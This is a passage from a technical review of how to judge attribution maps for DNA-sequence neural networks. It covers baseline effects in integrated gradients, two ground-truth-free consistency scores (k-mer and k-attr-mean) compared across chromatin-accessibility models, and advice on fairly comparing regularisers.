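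The baseline is a likely cause. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype as the baseline, and only 10–14% of people carried each planted dominant variant. Everyone else matched the baseline at that variant, so integrated gradients gave it an attribution of zero for them, which lowered its average score. SmoothGrad's noise moves inputs away from the baseline, which may be why recall rose to 0.99.

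The stability ranking also depends on the choice of score. Saliency has the lowest relative spread, but it is the least stable method in a supplementary table that appears to give the spread without dividing by the mean. The benchmark can't be used to rank regularisers because every network used batch normalisation and dropout.

### Choosing a network when the true explanation is unknown

Most real data don't come with known answers about which features matter. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that established tests of faithfulness typically need known attributions or artificial data, or examine only one model. Majdandzic and colleagues propose two scores that need no known answer. Both assume that real motifs recur across many DNA sequences while noise doesn't, so reliable attribution maps should mark the same patterns repeatedly.

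The k-mer score looks at the letters that the maps mark:

1. In each map, mark the positions with the top 10% of attributions.
2. Extend each marked stretch by two letters, because noisy maps often miss part of a motif.
3. Count how often each six-letter word appears in the marked stretches of all the test sequences.
4. Count how often each word appears anywhere in those sequences.
5. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is a word's frequency in the marked stretches and q is its overall frequency.

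Suppose there were only four possible words, all equally common. The score would be 0 if the maps marked all four equally often, 0.69 if they marked only two, equally often, and 1.39 if they marked only one.

The k-attr-mean score uses the attributions instead of the letters:

1. Apply the gradient correction to each map.
2. Average each letter's attributions over three neighbouring positions.
3. Convert the four averages into a point in three-dimensional space. Three numbers are enough because the correction makes the four averages sum to zero.
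4. For the top 10% of positions, record the direction of each point on a grid, with a weight based on its squared distance from the origin.
5. Blur the grid and compute the divergence between the original and the blurred version.

Recurring motifs produce tight clusters of directions, which blurring changes a lot. Noise scatters the points, so blurring changes little.

Majdandzic and colleagues report that both scores broadly follow the attribution signal-to-noise ratio on their synthetic DNA. The table shows rank correlations calculated from their averages for the 26 configurations in the previous section.

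| Correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio | All 26 | 13 exponential | 13 ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-attr-mean | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| k-mer | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| AUROC | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.78 |

The k-attr-mean score mostly distinguishes exponential networks from ReLU networks. It would have been useless for choosing a regulariser for a ReLU network, where the k-mer score did much better.

AUROC predicted map quality slightly better still among the ReLU configurations, so the claim that accuracy is uninformative is too strong for them. The correlation remains 0.72 without the three groups in which only three to five networks passed the accuracy filter. Pooling ReLU and exponential networks hides this pattern because exponential networks have clearer maps at the same AUROC. However, these correlations are between averages, so they are little help in identifying which of several networks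 with the same regulariser has the best maps.

Majdandzic and colleagues then applied the scores to 26 existing networks that predict chromatin accessibility, or how open each stretch of DNA is to proteins. They used saliency maps for 3,968 sequences from one human cell line. The table shows five of the networks. Those labelled "amount" predict the strength of the signal, while those labelled "peaks" only classify whether there is a significant signal.

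| Network | First activation | Predicts | Correlation with measured signal | k-attr-mean | k-mer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResidualBind-32 | exponential | amount | 0.686 | 0.257 | 0.087 |
| ResidualBind-base | ReLU | amount | 0.652 | 0.147 | 0.076 |
| CNN-32 | exponential | amount | 0.596 | 0.529 | 0.140 |
| Basenji | exponential | peaks | 0.557 | 0.613 | 0.203 |
| Basset | exponential | peaks | 0.515 | 0.567 | 0.021 |

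ResidualBind-32 was the best predictor of all 26 networks, but Basenji had the most consistent maps on both scores. Basenji's correlation may be lower partly because it was trained on peaks rather than amounts. But even among networks trained on amounts, CNN-32 had a higher k-attr-mean score than ResidualBind-32 and all the others.

A network can predict better without producing less consistent maps. In 12 pairs of networks that differed only in the first activation, the exponential version always had the higher k-attr-mean score and predicted better in nine pairs. The conflict in the table may therefore be due mainly to differences between architectures.

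The two scores can also give nearly opposite results for the same network. Basset had the second-highest k-attr-mean score of the 26 networks but the lowest k-mer score. Majdandzic and colleagues had no known answer to compare the maps with, so they could check them only by eye. They judged that maps with higher scores showed known motifs more clearly.

Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge that a network that has learned a few patterns well can get a higher k-mer score than one that has learned many, and they suggest also measuring the diversity of the patterns. In the four-word example, marking one word instead of two doubles the score. A motif whose importance depends on its surroundings may also lower the score, even if the network handles it correctly.

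Maps can also be consistent but wrong. The enzyme used to measure chromatin accessibility cuts some DNA sequences more readily than others. If a network learned this preference, its maps would mark the same sequences repeatedly, and both scores could be high. Researchers could test whether the network responds to a suspected motif by inserting it into many random sequences. To find out whether the motif matters in cells, they would have to change the cells' DNA and measure the result.

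### What a fair comparison of regularisers needs

The networks should be about equally accurate, but filtering by accuracy can leave very different numbers of networks to compare, as it did in the synthetic DNA experiment. Researchers should report all the runs or compare equal numbers of top networks. The share that passes the filter is also uncertain in small groups. When Apicella and colleagues estimated the share of networks close to the best accuracy, the estimate typically had a standard deviation of 0.10 for groups of 10 networks and 0.03 for groups of 100.

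Each regulariser also needs to be tested on several networks trained with different random seeds. The standard error of the difference between two regularisers' averages is 0.82 times the standard deviation across networks when each average covers three networks, and falls to 0.37 times with 15.

Each regulariser should get the same amount of tuning. Nagai and colleagues warn that uneven tuning can distort comparisons between models. The regularisation strength that gives the best accuracy may not give the best explanations, so it is more useful to report accuracy and explanation quality across a range of strengths than at a single setting. If researchers tune on planted motifs, they should make the final comparison on different ones.

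Using more than one explainer and more than one score also helps. For DNA, one explainer could be the input gradient and another could replace letters one at a time and measure how the output changes. A regulariser that improves only the gradient map has probably removed slopes that don't affect the output for valid sequences, while one that improves both maps has probably changed how the network responds to real DNA.

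Planted ground truth is the best standard where available, provided that researchers also confirm that the network uses the planted features by removing them and checking that the output changes. Simulations are always simpler than real data, but Krismer and colleagues argue that an architecture that does badly in simulation is unlikely to do better on noisier or smaller experimental datasets. Good results in simulation still need checking against experiments.
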